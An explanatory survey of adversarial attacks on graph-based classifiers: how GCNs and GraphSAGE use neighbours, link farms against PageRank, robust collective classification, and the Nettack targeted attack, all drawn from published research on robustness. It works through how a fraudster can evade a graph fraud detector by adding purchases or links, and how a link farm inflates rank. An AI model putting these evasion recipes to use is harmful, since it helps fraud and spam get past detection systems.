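# Neighbour context as a liability: how attackers exploit graph-based prediction by changing attributes and relationships

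## How a graph-based model uses neighbours, and what an attacker can change

In machine learning, a graph is a set of items and the links between them, such as papers and their citations, web pages and their hyperlinks, or marketplace accounts and the trades between them. The items are called nodes, the links are called edges, and a node's neighbours are the nodes that share an edge with it. Each node also has attributes, which are data about that node alone, such as the words of a paper or the age of an account. Node classification is the task of predicting a label for every node when only a few are labelled.

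A relational model predicts something about a node from the nodes linked to it as well as from the node's own attributes. The most common kind today is the graph neural network. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls it the default wherever data have relational structure, and surveys its uses in areas ranging from recommendation and drug discovery to fraud detection. Neighbour context is the information such a model takes from the nodes around a node. It usually makes predictions more accurate, but it also lets anyone who controls some of the links or neighbours change a prediction without altering the node itself.

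An account on an online marketplace might be two months old and have posted a handful of short reviews. Many honest newcomers and many fraudsters fit that description, so a classifier that sees only these attributes has little evidence and rates the account as only slightly more likely to be fraudulent than honest. But the account has also traded with four others, all of which look like members of a fraud ring. A human investigator would consider those trading partners, and a relational model does so by averaging over them.

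### Two ways to combine a node with its neighbours

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed the graph convolutional network, or GCN. One layer of it computes new representations for all nodes at once:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

The adjacency matrix $A$ of a graph with $N$ nodes is an $N \times N$ matrix with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix $I_N$ gives $\tilde{A} = A + I_N$, which links every node to itself so that its own data are included in the average. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde{D}_{ii} = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}$ counts the edges of node $i$, including the self-link. $H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers per node at layer $l$, starting with the attributes, $H^{(0)} = X$. Training adjusts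 the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The same layer is easier to read for a single node $i$ with neighbours $\mathcal{N}(i)$, writing $\tilde{d}_i$ for $\tilde{D}_{ii}$ and $h_i^{(l)}$ for the node's row of $H^{(l)}$:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\Big)$$

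The model applies the same learned weights to a node's own attributes as to its neighbours'. For the marketplace account with its four links, its own attributes are scaled by 1/5. Those of a neighbour whose only link is to this account are scaled by $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 2}$, about 0.32, and those of a neighbour with 99 links by about 0.04. A new account with a single link therefore counts for more than a well-established one, which helps an attacker who can create accounts. Kipf and Welling acknowledged that treating self-links and other links equally is a limiting assumption of the model, and suggested using $\tilde{A} = A + \lambda I_N$ with a learned $\lambda$ instead.

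Each layer extends the model's reach by one step, or "hop". The first layer combines the account's row with those of its trading partners. The second layer combines rows that already include information from their own neighbours, so a two-layer GCN draws on every account within two hops, including accounts that the owner has never dealt with. Kipf and Welling used two layers in their main experiments and found that two or three worked best.

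GraphSAGE, which Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) introduced in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, works on nodes that did not exist at training time, such as an account that opened this morning. Its layer has two steps:

$$h_{\mathcal{N}(v)}^{k} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}_k\big(\{h_u^{k-1} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big)$$

$$h_v^{k} = \sigma\big(W^{k} \cdot \mathrm{CONCAT}(h_v^{k-1},\, h_{\mathcal{N}(v)}^{k})\big)$$

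Here $h_v^k$ is the representation of node $v$ after layer $k$, and $h_v^0$ is its attribute vector. $\mathcal{N}(v)$ now stands for a random sample of fixed size from the neighbours of $v$. $\mathrm{AGGREGATE}_k$ combines the sampled vectors $h_u^{k-1}$ into one vector, in the simplest variant by taking their mean. $\mathrm{CONCAT}$ joins two vectors end to end, $W^k$ is again a trained weight matrix, and $\sigma$ is as before. Finally, the layer rescales each $h_v^k$ to length one. Hamilton and colleagues used two layers with sample sizes of 25 and 10, so the second hop includes at most 250 nodes. Adding the second layer raised accuracy by 10–15% on average, and further layers added at most 5%. Concatenation keeps a node's own vector separate from the neighbours' vector, so training can weight the two differently, which matters when an attacker controls a neighbour.

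### Why neighbours help

The benefit comes mostly from homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. Papers cite papers on their own topic, and fraudsters trade with accomplices. Measuring what the links contribute requires a graph-free baseline, a classifier for the same task that uses only each node's own attributes. The table compares graph-based and graph-free classifiers on six datasets. The first three rows give accuracy and the last three give F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Both are in percent.

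| Data | Average links per node | Graph-free baseline | Relational model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 4.0 | 55.1 | 81.5 (GCN) | Kipf and Welling |
| Citeseer (papers) | 2.8 | 46.5 | 70.3 (GCN) | Kipf and Welling |
| Pubmed (papers) | 4.5 | 71.4 | 79.0 (GCN) | Kipf and Welling |
| Web of Science (papers) | 9.2 | 57.5 | 82.0 (GraphSAGE, mean) | Hamilton and colleagues |
| Reddit (posts) | 492 | 58.5 | 95.0 (GraphSAGE, mean) | Hamilton and colleagues |
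| Protein interactions | 28.8 | 42.2 | 59.8 (GraphSAGE, mean) | Hamilton and colleagues |

These are large gains, but both baselines have limitations. Kipf and Welling trained on only 20 labelled papers per class, which is very little for a classifier that uses only the words. The Web of Science baseline uses some graph information, because its attributes include each paper's number of links. The gain also depends on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an ordinary neural network without the graph rivals or beats the relational model on Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, three benchmark graphs where linked nodes often differ in label.

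An average over five accounts can predict better than one account alone, partly because of homophily and partly because averaging cancels noise. In *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021) worked out how much it helps. They used the contextual stochastic block model, which generates random graphs with attributes. A coin toss puts each of $n$ nodes into one of two classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and $q$ if they are in different classes. Each node then gets $d$ numerical attributes, drawn from a bell curve with variance $1/d$ and a different centre for each class.

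Two classes are "linearly separable" if a flat boundary can put all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other. With attributes alone, this fails with high probability if the class centres are only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ apart. Replacing each node's attributes with the plain mean over the node and its neighbours lowers the threshold to about $1/\sqrt{dD}$, where $D \approx n(p+q)/2$ is the expected number of links per node. Up to logarithmic factors, the classes can then be $\sqrt{D}$ times closer together and still be separable, which is ten times closer with 100 links per node.

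In the proof, averaging has two opposing effects. It multiplies the distance between the centres by $(p-q)/(p+q)$, because some neighbours belong to the wrong class, and it divides the random noise by $\sqrt{D}$. In one of the paper's simulations, with $n = 400$, $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, the centres keep two thirds of their distance while the noise falls to about one eleventh, so the ratio of distance to noise increases roughly sevenfold.

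The theorem requires that $(p-q)/(p+q)$ not be close to zero and that the graph not be too sparse, with $p$ and $q$ above the order of $\log^2(n)/n$. Taken at face value, the second condition requires some sixty links per node in a graph the size of Cora, which has four per node. So the result explains why context helps but doesn't predict the numbers in the table. Baranwal and colleagues also show that the graph-free classifier does better than averaging when the attributes already separate the classes well and $q$ is close to $p$. When they added random edges between classes to three real graphs, the advantage of averaging shrank and sometimes reversed.

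Those extra edges were random. Averaging neighbours cancels noise only if their errors are independent, with some too high and some too low. The neighbours an attacker picks are all wrong in the same direction, so averaging more of them makes the prediction worse.

### What a few added links can do

In a simplified version of the marketplace example, each account has a single score, positive for fraud and negative for honest. The model averages the scores of an account and its neighbours, then classifies the account by the sign of the mean. If the account scores +0.2 and its four trading partners each score +1, the mean is (0.2 + 4)/5 = 0.84, and the model flags the account with far more confidence than its own attributes would justify.

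The fraudster now buys small items from honest sellers, each at −1. After $k$ such purchases the mean is

$$\frac{4.2 - k}{5 + k}.$$

Four purchases leave the mean barely positive, at 0.02. The fifth takes it to −0.08, and the account passes as honest. If the account had started with only one accomplice, the mean would have been 0.6, one purchase would have cut it to 0.07, and a second would have made it −0.2. In general, if a node has $m$ original neighbours at +1, an attacker must add $m + 1$ neighbours at −1 to change the answer. The number of links an attacker must add therefore depends almost entirely on how many genuine links the node started with, and a node with few of them is easy to manipulate.

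Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, point out that most nodes in real-world graphs have few links, so even a small budget of edge changes can cut a significant number of them off from their original neighbourhood. They conclude, contrary to the attack literature, that a node that has lost all its old neighbours and gained new ones may have a new correct label, in which case a model that changes its answer is right to do so. To test this, they generated graphs from the contextual stochastic block model, for which the best possible classifier can be calculated, and counted a change as adversarial only if that classifier's answer stayed the same. For most nodes, the best classifier's answer changed in a large share of the graphs that the usual budgets allow.

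This objection is stronger the more a label depends on a node's place in the network. In the synthetic graphs, links are part of the evidence for a node's class, so new links are new evidence. The marketplace account belongs to a fraudster no matter what he buys or from whom, so the objection is weak for fraud.

### What an attacker may change

Buying from honest sellers is one of several ways to attack a graph-based model. Günnemann's survey chapter in *Graph Neural Networks* sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, can change and knows, and most of the field uses some version of that scheme.

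An attacker can edit attributes, for instance by rewriting reviews, or add and delete edges. In an injection attack, the attacker leaves every existing account unchanged and registers new ones with chosen links and attributes. The aim may be to change the prediction for a single target node or to reduce the model's accuracy across the whole graph. The second is harder because one altered graph has to cause many errors at once.

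The type of attack also depends on timing. If the marketplace trained its model last month and the fraudster adds links today, this is an evasion attack, which changes the model's input but not the model. If the marketplace retrains on a graph that already contains his links, this is a poisoning attack, and the false links affect the model too. Poisoning is harder to plan because the attacker has to anticipate how each change will affect training. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) argues that poisoning is nevertheless the realistic case for models like the GCN, which usually train on the same graph that contains the nodes they will classify.

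The same paper distinguishes a direct attack, which edits the target node or its links, from an influencer attack, which edits only other nodes and their links. An influencer attack cannot work against a fixed classifier that uses no graph, because changing its prediction for an account requires changing that account. When the model uses neighbours, a fraudster who has hijacked a few accounts can use them to alter the prediction for an account he has no access to.

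Some limit on the changes is necessary, or the attacker could simply redraw the graph. Zügner and colleagues write it as

$$\sum_u \sum_i |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta,$$

where $X$ and $A$ are the original attributes and edges, $X'$ and $A'$ are those after the attack, and $\Delta$ is the budget. Their attributes are zeros and ones, so the left-hand side just counts changes. Other studies add a separate limit for each node. A count like this treats all changes as equally expensive. On a marketplace a purchase costs a few euros, and a two-year-old account costs two years or whatever the black market charges for one. Zügner and colleagues also require the altered graph to keep a similar distribution of links per node, so that the attack doesn't give itself away.

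A white-box attacker knows the graph, the model and its trained weights. A black-box attacker typically has the graph and perhaps the model's outputs, and can train a substitute model and design the attack against that. Attacks often transfer from one model to another, so keeping the model secret gives only limited protection. Günnemann prefers white-box tests because a model that withstands them will also withstand weaker attackers. When the model has a defence, the demanding test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

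A relational model that loses ten points under attack may still be the best available. Comparing it with its graph-free baseline is a natural way to judge how much damage is too much. The break-even budget is the smallest attack budget at which a relational model does no better than that baseline. Beyond it, the links are a liability and the operator would do better to discard them. The closest published match is the "trap threshold" in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (2026), a study of fraud detection that compares a detector with the same learner trained on node attributes only.

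Attacks can push a graph-based model past the break-even point, where it does worse than a model that ignores the graph. Seddik and Lutzeyer (2021), in *Node Feature Kernels Increase Graph Convolutional Network Robustness*, found on real datasets that disturbing the edges can leave a GCN significantly worse than an ordinary neural network that uses only the attributes. In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021), poisoning the edges around chosen target papers in Cora cut GraphSAGE's accuracy on those papers from 82.2% to 36.7%, while the graph-free network stayed at 64.4%. These results show that the attack exceeded the break-even budget, but two points are not enough to locate that budget. The comparison also favours the graph-free network, because edge changes can't affect it. Edits to a node's own attributes can, so a fair test of an attribute attack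 has to run it against both models.

### Anchor or carrier

Neighbour context might protect a prediction against attribute attacks. If the fraudster in the toy example changes his own attributes to look perfectly honest, moving his value from +0.2 to −1, the graph-free baseline classifies him as honest. The graph-based model still flags him, because the mean over his account and its four accomplices is (−1 + 4)/5 = 0.6. With a single accomplice, the mean would be zero. If he instead leaves his own account alone and changes three of the four accomplices from +1 to −1, the mean falls to −0.36 and the graph-based model misses him, while the graph-free baseline, at +0.2, still leans towards fraud.

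In 2018, Zügner and colleagues wrote that it was not foreseeable whether basing predictions on several nodes jointly would make them more robust or let a manipulated node affect the predictions for others. There is evidence for both. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) computes guaranteed bounds on the damage from flipped training labels, and finds that the network that ignores the graph is consistently the most vulnerable when the attacker can flip only a small share of the labels. Denser graphs and stronger homophily improved the guarantees. But the attacker in that study cannot change edges or attributes, and one would expect neighbours to help stabilise predictions under that restriction.

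*Graph Adversarial Training* (2019) gives an example with four nodes in which small changes to the attributes of two also alter the prediction for a third, whose own attributes are unchanged. The example shows that an attack can spread through neighbours, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The paper proposes training the model on such changes, which helped most on nodes with few links.

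## Link farms and political blogs before graph neural networks

Web search engines faced this problem long before graph neural networks existed. The earliest engines ranked a page by the words on it, and spammers soon learned to change the words. *Link Analysis*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, gives the example of a shirt seller who writes "movie" on his page thousands of times, in the same colour as the background, so that people searching for films land in his shop. Such tricks made early search almost useless. Google responded by relying more on other pages, partly as a defence against these attribute attacks. It used the words in and near the links to a page, and it computed a score called PageRank from the links themselves. Links are harder to manipulate because a spammer who controls every word on his own page still can't easily make other people link to it.

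### PageRank and the link farm

Simply counting incoming links would have been a poor defence, because the shirt seller could create a million pages that all link to his shop. PageRank also considers how important the linking pages are. The usual explanation involves an imaginary surfer who clicks on links at random. At each step the surfer follows a link from the current page with probability $\beta$, the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run:

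$$r(p) = \beta \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)} + \frac{1-\beta}{n}$$

The sum runs over the pages $q$ that link to $p$, $\omega(q)$ is the number of links leaving $q$, and $n$ is the number of pages on the web. $\beta$ is usually about 0.85. If every page has at least one outgoing link, the scores add up to one and their average is $1/n$.

Because of the last term, every page receives a small score, even a new and worthless one. A link farm collects these small scores. The spammer sets up one target page and $m$ supporting pages. Each supporting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Without links from outside, the search engine may never find the farm, so the spammer also posts a few links to it in comments on blogs and newspaper sites.

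Let $x$ be the score that reaches the target through the outside links, after damping, and let $y$ be the target's total score. Each supporting page gets $\beta y/m$ from the target and $(1-\beta)/n$ from random jumps, and passes on a fraction $\beta$ of the sum. Ignoring the target's own tiny share of the random jumps,

$$y = x + \beta m\left(\frac{\beta y}{m} + \frac{1-\beta}{n}\right) = x + \beta^2 y + \beta(1-\beta)\frac{m}{n},$$

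and solving for $y$ gives

$$y = \frac{x}{1-\beta^2} + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{m}{n} \approx 3.6\,x + 0.46\,\frac{m}{n} \quad \text{for } \beta = 0.85.$$

The factor of 3.6 comes from the links back to the target. The target passes 85% of its score to the supporting pages and they return 85% of that, so about 72% comes back on each round trip, and $1 + 0.72 + 0.72^2 + \dots$ is roughly 3.6. In the other term, each supporting page adds 0.46 of the average page's score, which is $1/n$, so a thousand worthless pages add 460 times that average. Outside links that deliver as much score as one average page has raise the target's score by as much as about eight supporting pages do.

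Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score, though some variants do equally well, such as a target that links back to only one supporting page. They also found that if the owners of two farms link their targets to each other and remove the links back to the supporting pages, both targets score higher than either could alone. They thought publishing this did little to help spammers, who already used all of these techniques widely. The main limit on the attack was money, since every extra page added domain and hosting costs, and also took time.

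A link farm is an injection attack that also uses some hijacked links from existing pages. It exploits PageRank, which is an extreme case of reliance on neighbour context because it uses none of a page's own attributes. Search engines combine PageRank with other signals, so a high PageRank helps a page rise in the results but doesn't guarantee a high position.

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, measured how much spam had reached high PageRank scores. They grouped the pages that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003 into 31 million sites and sorted the sites by PageRank. They then split the list into 20 groups with equal total PageRank and inspected 50 sites from each. In the second group (sites ranked 87th to 751st), almost 20% of the sites they could assess were spam. The share peaked at 50% in the ninth and tenth groups.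 These figures include every kind of spam and depend on one author's judgement, so they don't isolate the effect of link farms. They also don't show that search engines should have ignored links, because the alternative was to rank pages by their words, which spammers could fake even more easily.

### TrustRank and spam mass

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed a small change to the formula, called TrustRank, in which the random jumps lead only to sites that a person has checked. They assumed that good pages seldom link to bad ones, so a score that starts at good pages should mostly stay among them. They examined 1,250 candidate sites and kept 178 as starting points.

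This removes the $0.46\,m/n$ term for the link farm. Supporting pages no longer receive a score automatically, so adding more of them doesn't help. By the same algebra, however, the factor of 3.6 remains and multiplies any trust the farm gains through a comment on a reputable blog. In the AltaVista data, the top five groups by TrustRank contained virtually no spam, and spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average. But spammers had built those sites to exploit the ranking methods that already existed, so the test did not measure how well TrustRank resists spammers who adapt to it.

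TrustRank also puts some honest sites at a disadvantage. More than a third of the sites had no incoming links, and the method gives these a score of zero unless they are starting points. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison objected that the starting set may not cover the web's topics well and that the method favours larger communities. They proposed calculating trust separately for each topic and combining the results.

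A page with PageRank $r$ and TrustRank $t$ has a spam mass of $(r-t)/r$. If the page gets nearly all its PageRank from its own farm, $t$ is close to zero and its spam mass is close to one. The search engine can then demote the page or drop it from the index without working out how the farm is built. Search engines can also look for the typical shape of a farm, in which one page links to many pages that all link back, but spammers then switch to other shapes.

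It is less clear what search companies used. *Link-based spam detection* (Barkhin, Gyongyi and Pedersen, 2006), a patent application assigned to Yahoo!, describes a ranking method, which shows that the company was interested in the method but not that it deployed it. According to *Link Analysis*, search engines probably make routine use of a form of TrustRank based on domains with controlled membership, such as those of universities.

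### Labelling linked nodes together

PageRank produces a ranking, so the effect of an attack on it can't be measured as a change in classification accuracy. *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2013) studies collective classification, in which a model labels linked nodes together using their attributes and links, so each node's predicted label depends on those of its neighbours. Earlier research on training against attackers had treated each item as independent. Torkamani (2013) describes the same work at greater length in a project report of the same title.

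Their starting point was the associative Markov network, or AMN. It gives every possible labelling $y$ of the graph a score, and chooses the labelling with the highest:

$$S(x, y) = \sum_i \sum_j w_j^{y_i}\, x_{ij} \;+ \sum_{\substack{(i,i') \in E \\ y_i = y_{i'}}} w_e^{y_i}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if node $i$ has attribute $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j^k$ is the weight of that attribute as evidence for class $k$. $E$ is the set of edges. The second sum adds a bonus $w_e^k$ for every edge whose two ends both have label $k$. "Associative" means these bonuses are never negative, which builds homophily into the model. With two classes, a computer can find the best labelling exactly in reasonable time, even though the number of possible labellings doubles with each added node.

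An example with three blogs shows how links can help or hurt. Blog A links to B and C, and all three share the same true label. The words on A favour that label by 0.2, and the words on B and C favour it by 1 each. Each link between blogs given the same label adds 0.5 to the score. An attacker edits B until its words favour the wrong label by 0.4, so a classifier that ignores links now gets B wrong. The associative Markov network (AMN) still labels B correctly, because three correct labels score 0.2 − 0.4 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8, while getting only B wrong scores 0.2 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.7.

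If the attacker instead edits both B and C until their words favour the wrong label by 1, the AMN gets A wrong even though nobody has touched A. Giving all three blogs the wrong label scores 1.0, from the two links, while keeping only A correct scores 0.2. The classifier without links still gets A right.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training of an AMN looks for weights that make the true labelling outscore every alternative, by a larger margin the more nodes the alternative gets wrong. Torkamani and Lowd required this to hold even after an attacker has flipped up to $\Delta$ attributes anywhere in the graph, for instance by adding words to pages or deleting them. They called the result convex adversarial collective classification, or CACC:

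$$\min_{w,\; w_e \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \max_{x',\, y'} \big[\, S(x', y') - S(x', y) + H(y, y') \,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the true labelling, $y'$ is any labelling, and $x'$ is any version of the attributes that differs from the original in at most $\Delta$ places. $H$ counts the nodes on which the two labellings differ, and $C$ sets how much errors matter relative to the size of the weights. The inner maximum represents the attacker's most damaging change, and the outer minimum gives the weights that limit the damage.

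The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a false minimum. For any fixed attack and labelling, the expression in brackets is linear in the weights, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. However, there are far too many combinations of attacks and labellings to check. Torkamani and Lowd therefore let flips and labels take fractional values and replaced each product of an attribute and a label with an extra variable, which turned the attacker's problem into a linear program. They then replaced this program with its dual, a minimisation with the same optimal value. This left a single minimisation over the weights and the dual variables, which standard software could solve, in most cases in under a minute.

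A word is either on a page or not, so an attacker cannot make a fractional change to it. For two classes, Torkamani's proof handles this by treating each attribute as an extra node linked to the label it supports. The attacker's problem then becomes another associative Markov network, which is known to have a best solution in whole numbers. *Adversarial Relational Learning with Antagonistic Costs*, an earlier attempt by Torkamani and Lowd, set up the contest as a game that was not convex on the attacker's side, and the learning curves oscillated.

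### The experiment

Unlike an ordinary classifier, CACC uses links and trains against an attacker. Torkamani compared it with models that have only one of these properties or neither. The baselines that didn't use links were support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with a flat boundary.

| | Ordinary training | Training against a worst-case attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Own attributes only | SVM | Robust SVM |
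| Attributes and links | AMN | CACC |

The other three models are special cases of CACC. Setting its training budget $\Delta$ to zero gives the AMN, setting its link bonuses to zero gives the robust SVM, and doing both gives the plain SVM.

The tests used three kinds of data:

- **Synthetic graphs.** Each of ten graphs had 100 nodes in two classes and 30 attributes. Nodes had eight neighbours on average, seven of them in the same class. Half the nodes had attributes that gave almost no clue to their class, so a good classifier needed the links.
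- **Political blogs.** These came from a set of 1,490 liberal and conservative blogs from the 2004 US election. Torkamani collected their words again in February and May 2012, removed dead blogs and kept the 100 most informative words. The models trained on text from early May and classified text from late May.
- **Reuters articles.** The articles covered crude oil, grain, trade and foreign exchange. Each one had links to the two articles with the most similar wording, and 200 words served as attributes.

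The attacker knew the model's weights and changed the test data after training, which makes this a white-box evasion attack. The attacker's budget ranged from 0% to 25% of the attributes present in the data. Finding the changes that cause the most errors is computationally intractable in general, so the attacker instead maximised the loss in margin, using the same linear program as CACC's training. Torkamani also tuned the models on data with simulated attacks of 0%, 10% or 20%, to see what happened when the real attack was stronger or weaker than expected.

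Torkamani computed a separate attack for each model, including the two that ignore links. That makes the comparison much fairer than the one on Cora, where the attacker changed only edges.

### What happened to the error rates

At small budgets the ordinary AMN, trained without regard to attacks, made fewer errors than the robust SVM, so using links gave more protection than training against the attacker. This matches the first part of the three-blog example, where correct neighbours outweigh a few altered words.

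At larger budgets, the AMN's error on the political blogs jumped sharply, and in one or two of the eight rounds of testing it rose above that of the plain SVM. Torkamani attributes the jump to the model having mislabelled so many nodes that the links worsen its predictions for the rest. The same effect appeared more gradually on the synthetic graphs and the Reuters articles.

On those blog folds, the attack exceeded the break-even budget even though the baseline was also under attack. The size of that budget is uncertain because Torkamani shows the errors only as curves, and a jump in one or two folds is weak evidence of how often this happens. Because the attacker could use the whole budget anywhere in the graph, the results don't show how many of the errors were on blogs whose own words were unchanged. That number would be direct evidence for Torkamani's explanation.

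CACC had the lowest error at almost every attack budget and stayed robust where the AMN failed. On unattacked test data, tuning CACC for a 20% attack instead of none raised its error by less than one percentage point on the synthetic graphs and the Reuters articles, and slightly lowered it on the blogs. Torkamani suggests that robust training also helped CACC handle the blogs' changing vocabulary.

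Random changes to the same attributes did little harm to any of the four models, so a test with random noise alone would not have revealed the AMN's weakness.

The robust models also spread their weights over many words, while the ordinary ones gave a few words very high weights. Lowd explains in *Adversarial Statistical Relational AI* that if an attacker can change some attributes, no single attribute should have much influence on the prediction. He and Torkamani later showed that, for a slightly different kind of attacker, limiting the weights directly is equivalent to training against the attack. The published comparison of weights covers only words, so it does not show whether CACC also learned to rely less on links.

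CACC's success warrants caution for two reasons. First, its training and the test attack used the same measure of damage, so an attacker with a different objective might have done better. Second, the Reuters links were based on similarity between texts, but they stayed fixed when the attacker changed the words. In a working system, rewriting an article would also have changed its links.

### Why the attacker could not change links

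Torkamani and Lowd cited web spammers' fake links as a motivation, but their attacker could change only attributes. The proof for CACC depends on each attribute favouring one particular class, whereas an edge makes its two ends more likely to have the same label, whichever label that is. If the attacker can add or remove edges, each edge becomes a variable whose effect depends on two labels, and the network is no longer associative. Torkamani expected that any version with edge changes would almost certainly be non-convex.

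Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020) took up this case in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, two years after Zügner and colleagues used edge changes to attack GCNs. They simplified the attacker's problem and trained the AMN against a convex upper bound on the damage. This no longer guarantees the best possible weights, but they proved a limit on how far the solution can fall short. They report that the model was much more robust than the leading deep-learning methods of the time and lost little accuracy on unaltered data.

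## A targeted attack on a GCN in a citation network

Zhou and Vorobeychik defended collective classification against an attacker who edits links. Zügner and colleagues had already introduced such an attack on graph neural networks in 2018, with an algorithm called Nettack. Given one target node, such as a paper in a citation network, Nettack looks for a few changes to edges and attributes that make a GCN misclassify the target. It alters the graph separately for each target, so its success rate is the share of targets misclassified, not the model's accuracy on the whole graph.

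### The margin

Let $t$ be the target's true class and $p_c$ the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for the target. The attacker looks for altered edges and attributes, within the budget, that make the following as large as possible:

$$\max_{c \neq t}\; \ln\frac{p_c}{p_t}.$$

This is the margin by which the most likely wrong class beats the true one. If the model gives a paper's true topic a probability of 80% and the runner-up 15%, the margin is $\ln(0.15/0.80) \approx -1.67$. Once the margin rises above zero, the prediction is wrong, regardless of which wrong class wins.

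The problem is hard because these probabilities come from a model trained on the altered graph. Scoring a single change exactly would require retraining the model, and each step has thousands of possible changes.

### Planning against a simpler model

Zügner and colleagues get around this with a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in on which the attacker plans the changes before using them against the real model. Theirs is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between the layers. If $\hat{A}$ stands for the normalised adjacency matrix $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$, the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$ and the class scores are $Q = \hat{A}^2 X W$, with one row per node. Converting scores to probabilities shifts the logarithm by the same amount for every class, so that step cancels out of the margin. For a target $v_0$ the margin becomes

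$$\max_{c \neq t}\,\big(Q_{v_0 c} - Q_{v_0 t}\big).$$

The attacker trains $W$ once, on the unaltered graph, and keeps it fixed while choosing changes.

In this model, the entry $[\hat{A}^2]_{v_0 u}$ is the weight of paper $u$'s words in the target's score. Adding word $i$ to paper $u$ therefore changes the margin between class $c$ and the true class by $[\hat{A}^2]_{v_0 u}(W_{ic} - W_{it})$, which is the paper's weight times how much more the word adds to the score for class $c$ than to the score for the true class.

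Suppose that every paper has three links and that the links near the target form no loops. The target's words then have a weight of 0.25, each neighbour's words 0.125, and the words of each paper two links away 0.0625. An attacker who can edit only a neighbour's words therefore has half the effect per word of one who can edit the target's.

Adding a link has a larger effect than changing an attribute. If the attacker links the target to a paper on another topic, that paper enters with a weight of 0.08 and its three neighbours with about 0.045 each, roughly 0.21 in total. The new link brings in every word of all four papers, whereas an attribute change alters one word in one paper.

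Nettack chooses changes greedily. At each step it calculates the margin that every allowed change to an edge or a word would produce, makes the best change, and repeats this on the altered graph until the budget runs out. A greedy search can miss changes that work only in combination, so it may not find the most damaging attack. The search is fast because flipping one edge affects only the target's two-hop neighbourhood, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each affected entry of $\hat{A}^2$ in constant time.

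### Two tests for suspicious changes

A budget alone would still allow changes that stand out, so every change also has to pass a test.

For edges, the test compares the graph's degree distribution (how many nodes have one link, two links and so on) before and after the change. In many real networks this distribution roughly follows a power law, $p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$, where many nodes have few links and a few have very many. Zügner and colleagues fit one value of $\alpha$ to the original graph, another to the altered graph, and a third to both together. If the separate values fit the data noticeably better than the shared one, the attacker may not make the change. The threshold is so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time.

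For attributes, the test concerns which words occur together. The attacker may always delete a word, but may add word $i$ to paper $u$ only if

$$\frac{1}{|S_u|} \sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \sigma,$$

where $S_u$ is the set of words originally in the paper, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together in some paper, $d_j$ is the number of different words that $j$ occurs with, and $\sigma$ is half the highest value the sum could reach. Very common words have a large $d_j$, so sharing a paper with them counts for little. Without the tests, Nettack's most frequent changes to neural-network papers included the word "david", and those to papers on probabilistic models included "chemical". With the tests, the most frequent changes to neural-network papers involved words such as "bayesian" and "inference".

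The tests hardly weakened the attack. But the edge test measures the graph as a whole, where a handful of extra links makes little difference. A paper that suddenly went from three citations to eight would pass, even though anyone who checked that paper would notice.

### The experiment

Zügner and colleagues used three graphs:

- **Cora-ML**, with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links.
- **Citeseer**, with 2,110 papers and 3,757 links.
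- **PolBlogs**, with 1,222 blogs and 16,714 links, from the same 2004 election collection that Torkamani used.

They labelled 20% of the nodes and used half for training and half to decide when to stop training. From the remaining nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, they chose 40 targets: the 10 with the largest margin in favour of the true class, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 at random. They repeated this for five random splits of each graph.

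The budget was the target's number of links plus two, just enough for false neighbours to outnumber the real ones, as in the marketplace example, where it took $m+1$ honest sellers to outvote $m$ accomplices. Nettack could edit the target itself in the direct attack, but only five randomly chosen neighbours of the target in the influencer attack. The models were then retrained on the altered graph, which makes this a poisoning attack.

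Two simpler attacks served as comparisons. One links the target to random nodes from other classes. The other chooses changes by the gradient, or slope, of the loss, which poorly predicts a change's effect when an entry can only jump from 0 to 1.

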